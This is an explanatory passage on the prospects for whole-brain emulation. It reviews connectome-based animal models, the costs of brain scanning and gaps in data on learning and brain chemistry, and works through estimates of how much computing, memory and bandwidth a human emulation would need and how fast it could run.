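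Other neuroscientists objected that even a convincing virtual animal might reveal very little about its brain. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) illustrated this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. They wired 148 sensors in the body at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs, rewarding it for matching the movements of real flies. The virtual fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. The researchers called their model scientifically meaningless. All the learning took place in the added network, and they argued that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's wiring. The journal *eLife* judged the evidence for their basic claim solid but wanted more extensive analysis.

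In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of Janelia says any random network connected to the virtual body in this way might produce a walking fly. He adds that Eon has not published enough detail to show whether its model is more accurate than a random one. Shiu partly agrees, saying the fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

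Eon's fly may not work quite as its critics assume. The Transmitter reports that Eon joined the parts together using deep reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the sphinx, but Eon's own post describes walking programs trained by imitation and links set by hand. If Eon's description is right, no added network learned to interpret the connectome's output, so the sphinx is not an exact parallel. The objection to the walking still holds, because the control programs could already make the body walk.

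A fairer test of the connectome would scramble the wiring and check whether the virtual fly still grooms when dusty and eats when it reaches food. Shiu and colleagues ran such a test on the feeding circuit in 2024, and the real wiring clearly outperformed scrambled versions. Eon's post reports no such test for the embodied fly.

### Fish, mice and a speck of human cortex

Larval zebrafish have about 100,000 neurons and transparent bodies, so researchers can record activity across most of the brain in a living fish with a microscope. They have scanned whole larval brains finely enough to see the synapses, but people were still correcting the computer's tracing of neurons in 2025. Vishwanathan and colleagues built a simple model from about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in one fish's brainstem. It correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons responded to eye position in recordings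 from 20 fish.

Another project may allow a more demanding test. Lueckmann and colleagues recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish larva for about two hours, then preserved and scanned the same brain. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected its connectome in about a year. Modellers could then simulate the brain from its wiring and compare the simulated activity with the recording. They have not been able to do this for the FlyWire fly because nobody recorded its brain at this scale.

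A mouse has about 70 million neurons. The largest dense map of its brain, from the MICrONS project, covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. That volume contains about 120,000 neurons, and software found 523 million synapses among them. Much of the map still needs checking. In an Allen Institute podcast, the neuroscientist Andreas Tolias estimated that people had proofread the axons of about 1,000 neurons. Current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 percent of the brain.

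Mouse models also cover only part of the brain. In May 2026, the Allen Institute cited as an example a model of 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex, about 0.3 percent of a mouse's neurons. Modellers build detailed cortical circuits like this partly by estimating which types of cell are likely to connect, then generating connections that fit those estimates. Such models can help them learn how cortex works in general, but cannot reproduce what a particular mouse has learned. A piece of visual cortex also does not produce any behaviour by itself.

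The largest human sample, taken from the temporal cortex, is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the brain. Researchers identified about 16,000 cells in it and had fully proofread 104 neurons when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their survey. Asimov Press says PATHFINDER, a Google Research AI tool that traces neurons, allows proofreading at about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that rate, a cubic millimetre would take roughly 15,000 hours and a whole human brain about 21 billion hours.

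Human-scale simulations have the same problem. The wiring of Fudan University's 86-billion-neuron model was extrapolated from an MRI scan, which cannot show individual neurons. The model also averages only 600 synapses per neuron, while a human brain has five to ten times as many. It was a test of whether computers could handle that many neurons, not a copy of anyone's brain.

Stanford University is taking a different approach to the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported in November that scientists there plan to collect data over five years and train a model on it, though it is unclear how useful or feasible this would be. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) lists ten recording campaigns. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, then describe what they experienced.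 A powerful MRI scanner locates their brain activity, and magnetic sensors near the scalp track its timing.

Neither method can pick out single neurons, and the project does not start from a wiring map, so the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation. The term "digital twin" can hide this difference. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) uses it for a model of the mouse visual cortex trained on recordings, and Shiu used it for a fly model based on a connectome.

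Training models on recordings also takes a lot of data, even for small nervous systems. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, based on how quickly errors fell as data was added, that predicting 180 time steps (about two minutes) would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

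### What scanning costs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm, in 2025 dollars, to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. The total is about $5 million for the whole worm and $10 million for a fish with 100,000 neurons. The fish estimate is less certain because the proofreading is unfinished.

At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion. A 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and that proofreading, in which people check the computer's work, would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years, and the whole project could take 17 years.

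Asimov Press now claims that the job could take about five years and cost $100 million, or $1.43 per neuron. That is about one-seventieth of the cost per neuron in the recent fish work. PATHFINDER would provide part of the saving by reducing proofreading. The rest depends on changing how laboratories label and photograph the tissue.

Electron microscopes are slow and miss most of a cell's chemistry. Expansion microscopy uses light microscopes instead. Technicians add a polymer that swells and stretches the tissue evenly, up to about 20 times in each direction, which makes details that were too small for an ordinary light microscope large enough to see. Labels attached to particular proteins survive the process, so a scan can also show a synapse's type. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, has given neurons different combinations of proteins, which such labels show as different colours.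 If tracing software loses track of an axon, it can look for a fragment with the same colours further on.

Laboratories have demonstrated the main parts of this plan separately. Expansion microscopes have reached a resolution of about 20 nanometres in mouse cortex, enough to trace every neuron in a sample. Other systems have imaged whole mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes can, but less sharply. The colour labels have worked in proof-of-concept experiments. Nobody has yet combined all of this across a whole mouse brain, so the $100 million target seems optimistic.

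A human brain has nearly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's. If cost rose in proportion, scanning one human brain would cost close to $300 billion even by the optimistic mouse estimate. At $100 per neuron, it would cost $8.6 trillion. Methods good enough for a mouse would have to improve again before anyone could afford a human scan, and some problems might get worse with size, since software has more chances to lose track of a longer axon. There is no known physical barrier to scanning a human brain. Preserved tissue does not decay, so many microscopes can work on it for years.

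### Learning and brain chemistry

Better scanning would still not show how synapses change, because a scan records a brain at one moment, after death. It can show that a synapse is large, and therefore probably strong, but not what would have made it stronger or weaker. To find that out, researchers would need to observe the same synapse before and after the animal learned something, which is impossible when scanning destroys the brain.

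Large-scale methods for recording living brains measure the activity of neurons but not the strength of the synapses between them, and no current method can track the changing strengths of all the synapses in an intact brain. Coverage of neurons is also incomplete. Researchers can record about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain at once, about half of a worm's neurons, and about a million neurons in a mouse. The usual method detects calcium entering active cells. It typically takes between 1 and 30 readings a second, too slow to catch every spike, and sessions last minutes or hours.

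Modellers can add a learning rule themselves. One common rule strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it when the sending neuron fires just after. But a brain has many types of synapse, which may follow different rules. A wrong rule might not show up in a brief test like those of the fly model, yet it could gradually make an emulation inaccurate if it ran for months.

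Chemical modulation is the other large omission. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and researchers have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptide and receptor, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes neuropeptides. Neuropeptides can act quickly as well as slowly. When Randi and colleagues tested 23,433 pairs of worm neurons, many of the fast effects depended on the packets in which cells release neuropeptides. In zebrafish, researchers have working sensors for only a handful of chemical messengers, but the fish's brain has more than 100 neuropeptides. Current fly models leave out how hunger, arousal and readiness to lay eggs change a fly's response to the same taste.

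Small samples of brain tissue can miss chemical systems almost entirely. SciTechDaily's *Researchers Map the Brain’s Mysterious “Blue Place” and Discover a Record-Breaking Neuron* describes work on the locus coeruleus, a tiny cluster of cells in the mouse brainstem that releases norepinephrine and helps control attention and learning. The axons of these cells average about 35 centimetres in total length, and one measured just over 70. A single cell can supply a large part of the cortex. A cubic millimetre of cortex would contain pieces of these axons but not their cell bodies, which are in the brainstem.

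Small animals offer the best chance of finding out how much biological detail an emulation needs. In 2023, Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically activating neurons in the worm C. elegans and recording the effects, to work out how every neuron responds to its inputs. This would take thousands of hours of experiments. Modellers could then add plasticity or neuropeptides to a worm model one at a time and see which made it behave more like a worm. The Allen Institute reports an estimate that full emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish brain could arrive in three to eight years. That may be realistic for a model that reacts as the animal does over a few minutes, but a model that also learns as the animal does looks much harder to build, because researchers have no complete set of learning rules.

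## How much computing and memory one human brain would need

A team with a complete scan and the right learning rules would still need a computer that could run them. Estimates of that computer's size range from about one modern chip to more hardware than anyone could build. They differ partly because they assume different levels of detail, and partly because some are for copying the brain's mechanism and others are for matching what the brain can do by any method that works.

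Matching a human ability can take far less computing than emulating the brain that has it. A pocket calculator multiplies two long numbers in a tiny number of operations, while emulating the neurons of someone doing the same calculation on paper would take an enormous number. An emulation's requirements are an upper limit on the computing needed for human abilities, because a computer that can run a working emulation has enough power for those abilities. But a low estimate for matching abilities does not mean that an emulation would need little computing.

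### Matching the brain's abilities

In 2020, Joe Carlsmith estimated for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, how much computing power a machine would need to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and consulted more than 30 experts. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10^21. Both estimates assume that the right software exists and that the computer has enough memory and bandwidth to keep its processors busy.

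One of his methods estimates the computing needed to run a model of the brain's signalling that is detailed enough to do the brain's tasks. He found answers between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. As a rough example, if 170 trillion synapses each pass on one spike a second, and each spike takes about six operations to process, the total is about 10^15 FLOP/s.

Another method starts with the computing needed to imitate a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, and scales it up to the whole brain. Hans Moravec did this with the retina and estimated that the whole brain would need about 10^14 instructions per second. Carlsmith gave this method less weight, partly because the rest of the brain may not work like the retina.

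Carlsmith also considered a limit from physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. At body temperature, the brain's power of roughly 20 watts is enough for at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that the required FLOP/s exceeds this kind of limit, though he did not consider the argument conclusive. He also warned that the experts he spoke to may have favoured low estimates.

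Ray Kurzweil estimated in 1999 that a human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, a figure Sandberg and Bostrom list in an appendix. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second for each connection. An emulation that copies the brain's mechanism can need tens of thousands of operations per second for the same connection, because it also has to simulate how the synapse recovers between signals. Kurzweil and Carlsmith could leave that out wherever it makes no difference to the task, which is the main reason their figures are lower than those for emulation.

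Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s on the matrix arithmetic that neural networks use. A single H100 might therefore be fast enough to match a human brain's abilities on Carlsmith's central estimate, but it would fall far short of what an emulation would need.

### Copying the mechanism, level by level

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing and memory needed to copy the brain's mechanism at most of their eleven levels of detail. To estimate computing, they multiplied the number of things the model tracks by the operations per update and the updates per second. In the table, a petabyte (PB) is a million gigabytes and an exabyte (EB) is a thousand petabytes.

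| Level | Things tracked | Updates per second | FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 100 | 10^15 | 0.05 PB |
| 4. Spiking network | 10^15 connections | 1,000 | 10^18 | 8 PB |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 10,000 | 10^22 | 10 PB |
| 6. Metabolome | 10^18 concentrations | 10,000 | 10^25 | 1 EB |
| 7. Proteome | 10^19 concentrations | 10,000 | 10^26 | 10 EB |
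| 8. Protein complexes | 10^20 states | 10,000 | 10^27 | 100 EB |
| 9. Where complexes lie | 10^21 states | 1 million | 10^30 | 1,000 EB |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 | 310 million EB |

They called these order-of-magnitude estimates "quite debatable", and some of them do not match their inputs. At level 4, 10^15 connections with 10 operations each, updated 1,000 times a second, require 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times the printed 10^18. At level 5, they allow 1,000 operations per millisecond for each compartment, which gives 10^21 FLOP/s, a tenth of the printed 10^22.

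The roadmap's appendix contains a larger error in the memory requirement for one detailed model of neurons and ion channels. It lists 1.12 × 10^28 bits, which Zanichelli and colleagues repeat as the top of the 2008 range. But the model has 10^15 compartments of 14 bytes each, which comes to only 1.12 × 10^17 bits, or 14 petabytes. The error makes the model look impossible to store, when it would need less than three times the fast memory of an existing supercomputer.

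Even with these corrections, levels 4 to 6, which most of the workshop's participants favoured, differ a millionfold in FLOP/s, so the choice of level affects the estimate far more than any other number in the calculation.

### A moderately detailed brain, worked through

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing needs of two much more specific models. The simpler one uses integrate-and-fire neurons. The other, which they call moderately complex, divides each neuron into five compartments described by Hodgkin–Huxley equations. Its synapses follow the Tsodyks–Markram model, in which a synapse has a limited stock of transmitter that runs down with use and then recovers. The synapse model includes short-lived changes in strength but no long-term plasticity.

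Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repository*, released the 24 datasets behind the survey. The moderately complex scenario needs about 3.45 million FLOP/s for each neuron and 80,000 for each synapse. With 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses:

- neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s
- synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10^4 ≈ 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- total: about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

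The operation counts for synapses and compartments both look reasonable. The model updates everything every 0.1 milliseconds, and each synapse gets 8 operations per update, enough to advance its three changing quantities by one small step. Each of a neuron's five compartments gets 690 operations per millisecond, which is within the survey's usual range for a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, from a few hundred to well over a thousand.

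Synapses account for 98 percent of the total. A neuron takes about 43 times as many resources to simulate as a synapse, but the brain has nearly 2,000 synapses for every neuron.

The total is also far below the 2008 figure for the same level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed about 10,000 compartments per neuron, roughly one for each synapse, whereas this model has five. The model is "moderately complex" only compared with integrate-and-fire neurons.

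Simulating the body and its surroundings would add very little to the computing needed. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate about 10^14 FLOP/s for a full body and several times that for a convincing environment, together well under a thousandth of what the brain needs. None of these figures includes the computing needed to fit the model to recordings beforehand, which Zanichelli and colleagues found too little evidence to estimate.

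### Why three ways of counting chips disagree

How many H100s this takes depends on which resource runs out first.

| Resource | The brain model needs | One H100 provides | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s | about 200,000 |
| Memory capacity | 2.7 PB | 80 GB | about 34,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 27 EB per second | about 3 TB per second | about 9 million |

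The arithmetic row is based on the H100's ordinary processing units. The 10^15 figure is for its faster tensor cores, which multiply large, dense tables of numbers. Tensor cores would probably be of little use for emulating a brain, because a brain's connections are sparse and irregular.

The memory figure is based on 16 bytes per synapse, with 4 bytes for each of three changing quantities and 4 for the address of the receiving neuron. The neurons' own state adds less than 1 percent.

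The bandwidth figure is those 16 bytes multiplied by 170 trillion synapses and 10,000 updates a second. It covers only reading the values, and the program also has to write them back. An H100 can do about 22 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory, but the synapse model does only half an operation per byte, so the processors would spend nearly all their time waiting for data. Even if better programming kept nine-tenths of the traffic off the main memory, the model would still need 900,000 chips.

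This imbalance has been growing for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has risen about threefold, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Memory capacity has also lagged behind processing speed. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has about 42,400 times the processing speed of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004, but only 540 times the memory. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the storage requirement to be easier to meet than real-time processing. Zanichelli and colleagues now name memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for models of mammal brains.

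It also weakens one of their comparisons. They judged that Colossus, a cluster xAI built from 100,000 H100s in 2024, could run a human emulation at this level, citing its theoretical speed of more than 10^20 FLOP/s. That figure counts the chips' tensor cores. Using only the ordinary arithmetic units, Colossus has about half the computing speed the model needs. It also has only about a ninetieth of the bandwidth needed, though it has plenty of memory, about 8 petabytes.

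### Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives

Most of the bandwidth in this calculation is wasted. If a neuron fires once a second, its outgoing synapses receive no new spike in 9,999 of the 10,000 time steps, but a clock-driven program still reads and rewrites every synapse at every step. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Between spikes, the quantities in a Tsodyks–Markram synapse change along known curves, so the program can find their current values in one calculation, add the effect of the new spike and store the result.

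Each such event takes about 100 operations. At one spike per second, a synapse then needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, and all the synapses together need about 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

The neurons do not benefit, because their voltages change continuously and the Hodgkin–Huxley equations have no comparable shortcut. Their requirement stays at 3.0 × 10^17, so the total falls to about 3.1 × 10^17, a 44-fold reduction. At three spikes per second, the reduction is about 40-fold. Even if the synapses needed no computation, the neurons would limit the reduction to 47-fold, so Zanichelli and colleagues cannot be right, on these inputs, that requirements in this scenario fall by several orders of magnitude.

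Sandberg and Bostrom, by contrast, had concluded that event-driven simulation would be no faster for a brain. They assumed 10,000 synapses per neuron and one spike per second through each. A neuron would then receive 10,000 spikes a second, so updating it at every arrival would take as much work as updating it every 0.1 milliseconds. The two results are compatible because the 2008 comparison was about when to update neurons, and its clock-driven version already processed synapses only when spikes passed through them. The most efficient program probably combines the two methods, updating neurons at fixed intervals and synapses only when spikes arrive.

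Bandwidth needs fall even further. If each event moves 64 bytes, the synapses need about 11 petabytes per second instead of 27 exabytes. That would take about 3,600 H100s running at peak bandwidth. But spikes arrive at scattered memory addresses, where chips may reach only 10 to 30 percent of that peak, so the number needed would rise to between 12,000 and 36,000.

Reading the neurons' state at every step also takes bandwidth. With four variables per compartment, it would occupy about 23,000 more chips. Careful programming could reduce this, because spikes take time to travel, so the program can advance a neuron by several steps before writing its state back to memory. The bandwidth requirement therefore drops from 9 million chips to tens of thousands, while arithmetic needs fewer than 5,000 and memory capacity still requires 34,000. If neurons fire about once a second and the software is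 good, memory capacity determines how many chips the emulation needs.

Specialised event-driven hardware has the same problem. Intel's Hala Point system, at Sandia National Laboratories, holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 such systems could hold the brain's neurons, but holding its synapses would take more than 1,300.

### Two old supercomputer runs

Counting the operations in an equation can be a poor guide to how much computing a program uses. Sandberg and Bostrom describe two simulations on IBM's Blue Gene supercomputers that allow a rough check.

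One simulation, from 2006, was close to the moderately complex scenario. It had 22 million six-compartment neurons and 11 billion synapses, each with three changing quantities. It used a nominal capacity of 11.5 trillion FLOP/s and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second of brain time. That is about 6 million operations per synapse for each second of brain time, roughly 70 times the estimate from the equations alone. At the same rate, simulating a human brain in real time would need about 10^21 FLOP/s.

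The other simulation, from 2007, had 8 million simple neurons with 6,300 synapses each. It included a learning rule, and the neurons fired rarely. The programmers optimised the synapse updates and bundled spikes into shared messages to reduce traffic between processors. It ran only ten times slower than real time on 4,096 processors, with about the same total nominal capacity as those used in the 2006 run. That works out at about 2,300 operations per synapse per second of brain time, or 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a human brain.

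Both extrapolations assume that a program can grow thousands of times larger without losing efficiency, which is optimistic. The gap between them comes partly from the simpler neurons in the 2007 model. The second result is close to the event-driven estimate above, so 3 × 10^17 is not an absurd target, although the first result shows that a program can miss it by a wide margin.

### Fitting the synapses into memory

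The figure of 34,000 H100s is for a brain that cannot learn. Simulating long-term plasticity requires storing more data about each synapse, such as traces of recent spikes, a calcium level and markers for changes that are becoming permanent. This could plausibly take another 16 bytes per synapse, which would double the memory to 5.4 petabytes and the number of H100s to 68,000.

Programmers could save space by storing the changing quantities at half precision, in 2 bytes each instead of 4. The address has to stay at 4 bytes, so a synapse that can learn would need 18 bytes. Half precision may not work for all the learning variables, because many small changes in strength could each round to zero. If those variables stay at full precision, each synapse would need 26 bytes and the whole brain about 55,000 chips.

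The remaining option is pruning, which means deleting the weakest synapses. The brain has many weak synapses and a few very strong ones, so removing the weakest half or more might not change its activity much. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for chips with 288 gigabytes of memory, such as Nvidia's more recent B300.

| Version of the model | Bytes per synapse | Memory | H100s | 288 GB chips |
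|---|---|---|---|---|
| No long-term learning | 16 | 2.7 PB | 34,000 | 9,400 |
| Learning, full precision | 32 | 5.4 PB | 68,000 | 19,000 |
| Learning, half precision | 18 | 3.1 PB | 38,000 | 11,000 |
| Same, half the synapses deleted | 18 | 1.5 PB | 19,000 | 5,300 |
| Same, three-quarters deleted | 18 | 0.8 PB | 10,000 | 2,700 |

A learning emulation at this level of detail would therefore need about 10,000 to 40,000 H100s or their equivalent, if half precision works. Any figure below 40,000 depends on pruning, which nobody has tested on a detailed brain model.

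Many synapses are "silent", meaning they lack the receptors for fast signals until stimulation switches them on. Pruning every synapse with no present effect would remove these too, and the emulation might then react normally but learn badly. The upper end of the range therefore seems the safer guide for an emulation that has to do a job.

Newer chips reduce the number needed but do not remove the imbalance between memory and bandwidth. The B300 has 3.6 times the H100's memory but less than three times its bandwidth, so bandwidth would be tighter in a machine with just enough B300s to hold the synapses than in an H100 machine. Pruning has a similar effect, because it saves memory without reducing the traffic from the neurons.

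Another way to save memory is to avoid storing the connections. In 2005, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a simulation with 100 billion neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors. His program regenerated each neuron's connections from a rule whenever it needed them. Simulating one second of brain activity took 50 days. The method works for a made-up network, but a particular person's connections do not follow from a rule, so an emulation has to store them.

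### Comparison with existing machines

Several existing machines have enough memory for one emulation. Colossus in its 2024 form could hold the learning version at full precision in about two-thirds of its memory. The same version would nearly fill El Capitan's fast memory, which is just over 5.4 petabytes. AI companies have built bigger clusters since 2024, so one emulation would take up only part of the memory at the largest sites of 2026.

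A simulation at Fudan University modelled 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. In *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, Wang and Aimone (2024) estimate that it had about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of the computing power of an exascale computer (10^18 floating-point operations per second). They conclude that the largest computers are "in the ballpark" for modelling every synapse.

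That conclusion is about size, not speed. The Fudan model ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, so it would have needed around 10^19 FLOP/s to keep up with a brain, assuming that its speed increased in proportion to the number of processors. It also had simpler neurons and fewer than a third of the synapses assumed above. Much of the effort went into communication between processors. To reduce congestion, the Fudan team let nearby processors exchange data directly and sent traffic between groups through a single bridge.

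### What would raise the estimate

The number of synapses is the simplest source of error. If the brain has 1,000 trillion synapses, the top of the accepted range, even the emulation without learning would need 16 petabytes of memory and 200,000 H100 GPUs.

A more complicated learning rule could require more than that. Some modellers think synapses change strength according to their calcium level, which rises and falls continuously. If the program had to update calcium 100 times a second in every synapse, reading one 4-byte value each time would take up the bandwidth of about 23,000 H100s, and reading all 32 bytes would take up that of 180,000. This would bring back the bandwidth problem that event-driven simulation had removed, unless someone found a formula that gives the calcium level at each spike without computing the steps in between.

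Biologists have linked about 200 kinds of molecule to synaptic plasticity, and Sandberg and Bostrom mention models of a single synapse that include more than 30. Storing 30 extra numbers for every synapse would take another 20 petabytes, the memory of about 255,000 H100s. Sandberg and Bostrom note that many of these reactions may duplicate one another. If so, they think a handful of variables would account for most of what experimenters observe.

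More detailed neuron models would require more arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues say that a highly detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. With 500 compartments per neuron instead of five, the neurons alone would take 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 440,000 H100s, and event-driven simulation would not reduce this. Wang and Aimone expect that learning and realistic dendrites could eventually make neurons, rather than synapses, account for most of the computation. They also point out that real synapses are unreliable, and a model that includes this randomness has to generate a random number for every spike a synapse receives.

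Neither scenario from 2025 includes glia or neuromodulators. The brain has roughly as many non-neuronal cells as neurons. If each one took as much computation to model as a five-compartment neuron, the event-driven arithmetic would double, but memory would hardly change. Glia probably work more slowly than neurons, which would reduce the computation they need. They could need much more if each one affects thousands of synapses separately.

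Chemicals that drift between cells need a different kind of model because they do not follow the wiring. One approach divides the brain into small cubes and tracks the concentrations in each. With cubes a hundredth of a millimetre wide, a brain of 1.4 litres contains 1.4 trillion of them. The 2008 roadmap gives 1.4 × 10^18, which is a million times too many. Tracking 200 neuromodulators in every cube would take about 1.1 petabytes, the memory of 14,000 H100s, which is a large addition but modest compared with what the synapses need.

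Emulating a brain down to the chemistry inside its neurons would be infeasible. At the 2008 figure of 10^25 FLOP/s for level 6, it would take about 150 billion H100s. Simulating individual atoms is even harder. Researchers use atomic simulations to study single ion channels, usually for billionths of a second or less and at most for a few millionths. Zanichelli and colleagues think these simulations will contribute indirectly, by supplying accurate numbers for simpler models.

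### What would lower it

Simpler neuron models can greatly reduce the arithmetic needed. Izhikevich's 2003 model has only two variables. By his own count, it takes 13 operations to simulate one millisecond of a neuron's activity, against 1,200 for a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, and reproduces slightly more of the firing patterns seen in real neurons. With event-driven synapses, simulating the whole brain this way would take about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, the same as Kurzweil's estimate. Fewer than 300 H100s could do that much arithmetic.

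But the emulation would still need tens of thousands of chips, because simplifying the neurons does not reduce the memory needed for the synapses. The saving in arithmetic is also disputed, as other researchers have found that Izhikevich's model can need hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond to give accurate results. The model might also leave out something important, such as interactions between signals within a single dendrite before they reach the cell body.

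Distillation could reduce computing needs more radically. Engineers would run an emulation, record its activity and train a smaller neural network to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The gap between the 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s needed to simulate the brain's mechanism and Carlsmith's 10^15 to match its abilities suggests that distillation could cut computing by a factor of up to 10,000, but it does not show that training would achieve this. Carlsmith notes that some neural networks trained to imitate neurons in the retina suggest higher requirements than his central range, though he treats this as weak evidence.

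How well distillation works would depend on the available training data. If the brain divides neatly into regions, engineers could train a separate network for each one on its incoming and outgoing spikes, and a running emulation would produce an enormous amount of this data. If the regions are too entangled for that, engineers would have to train on the emulation's speech and movements, which carry far less information per second.

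Imitating the next few seconds of someone's behaviour is probably much easier than imitating how that person changes. To learn how a scientist's opinions develop over a decade, a network might need examples from emulations that had run for years of brain time. A network trained only on short recordings could pass for the original in conversation but learn from experience quite differently.

Distillation cannot reduce the computing that the first emulation needs, because the training data has to come from an emulation that already works. A network trained only to match a brain's outputs would also be a simulation, not an emulation. Training a separate network for each region would keep more of the original's causal structure but save less computing, since all the long-distance connections between regions would have to stay.

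## Whether an emulation could run in real time or faster

Signals in a computer travel at about 200 million metres per second, two million times faster than spikes in the brain's fastest axons, which travel at roughly 100 metres per second. This difference is the basis of a common claim that an emulated mind would think a million or more times faster than a person. Some writers treat the ratio itself as the possible speedup.

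That ratio compares the speed of individual parts, but the speed of an emulation also depends on how much work each part has to do and how long the chips take to communicate. In a brain, every neuron and synapse is a separate part, and they all work at once. A computer has far fewer parts, so each has to do the work of many neurons. An H100 has about 17,000 arithmetic units. If 20,000 of these chips ran one brain, each unit would have to simulate about 250 neurons in turn, along with a quarter of a million synapses or more. The chips would also have to keep exchanging spikes, so that no neuron was updated before its incoming signals arrived.

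### The time available for each step

Programs usually advance a brain model in steps of 100 microseconds of brain time. To keep up with a real brain, the computer has to finish each step within 100 microseconds of clock time. To run N times as fast, it has 100/N microseconds. In that time, every chip has to update its neurons, send out their spikes, collect the spikes arriving from other chips and apply their effects.

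An emulation using the five-compartment neurons of the "moderately complex" model would need roughly 20,000 H100s to hold the brain if half the synapses can be left out.

- Each chip holds 86 billion / 20,000 = 4.3 million neurons.
- Each neuron takes 345 operations per step, so each chip has to do about 1.5 billion.
- At half precision, an H100's ordinary units do about 1.3 × 10^14 operations per second, so the arithmetic takes about 11 microseconds.

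At 5 times real time, each step has to fit into 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for everything other than the arithmetic. At 10 times real time, each step has only 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the arithmetic.

The figure of 11 microseconds is a best case that assumes the chips reach their peak speed and half precision is good enough for the neurons' voltages. The second assumption is doubtful near the firing threshold, where a small rounding error can decide whether a neuron fires. At full precision, the arithmetic takes 22 microseconds, which is too slow for the emulation to run at 5 times real time.

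Memory traffic looks like a tighter limit. With event-driven synapses and one spike per second, each chip has to move about 27 megabytes per step. An H100 could do that in 9 microseconds at its peak bandwidth, but scattered addresses would increase the time to between 30 and 90 microseconds, which allows a speed factor of only about 1 to 3. Reading the neurons' state at every step would take more than 50 microseconds by itself, so the program would also have to read it less often. On this machine, the arithmetic would permit 5 times real time, but close to real time is a more believable target.

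### What more chips would change

Adding chips shortens the calculation, since each one holds fewer neurons, but it does not shorten the time a message takes to travel. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one hop through the network of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, takes 1.07 microseconds. A message crossing a large machine may need several hops, and the chips also need time to pack and unpack the spikes.

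The table shows how the speed factor would change with the number of chips if communication took 1 or 5 microseconds per step. It leaves out memory traffic, so the real speeds would be lower.

| H100s | Arithmetic per step | Speed factor, 1 µs of communication | Speed factor, 5 µs of communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 11.4 µs | 8 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 2.3 µs | 30 | 14 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 µs | 47 | 16 |
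| 1 million | 0.2 µs | 81 | 19 |

If each step includes 5 microseconds of communication, going from 100,000 chips to a million raises the speed by only about 40 percent. To run at 100 times real time, an emulation must complete each step in 1 microsecond, which is less time than a single network hop takes on LineShine.

The table also optimistically assumes that communication time is fixed, when it can grow with the number of chips. In *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) ran a model of one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons, on Graphcore chips. The model ran 22.7 times faster than real time on four chips, but at most 15.6 times faster on eight.

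More hardware speeds up a simulation as long as calculation takes up most of each step. When Feng and colleagues added nodes to a simulation of fixed size, its speed rose almost in proportion, with 94 percent efficiency. Extra nodes help less once the time for a step gets close to the time it takes to send a message between them.

### Which assumptions could change

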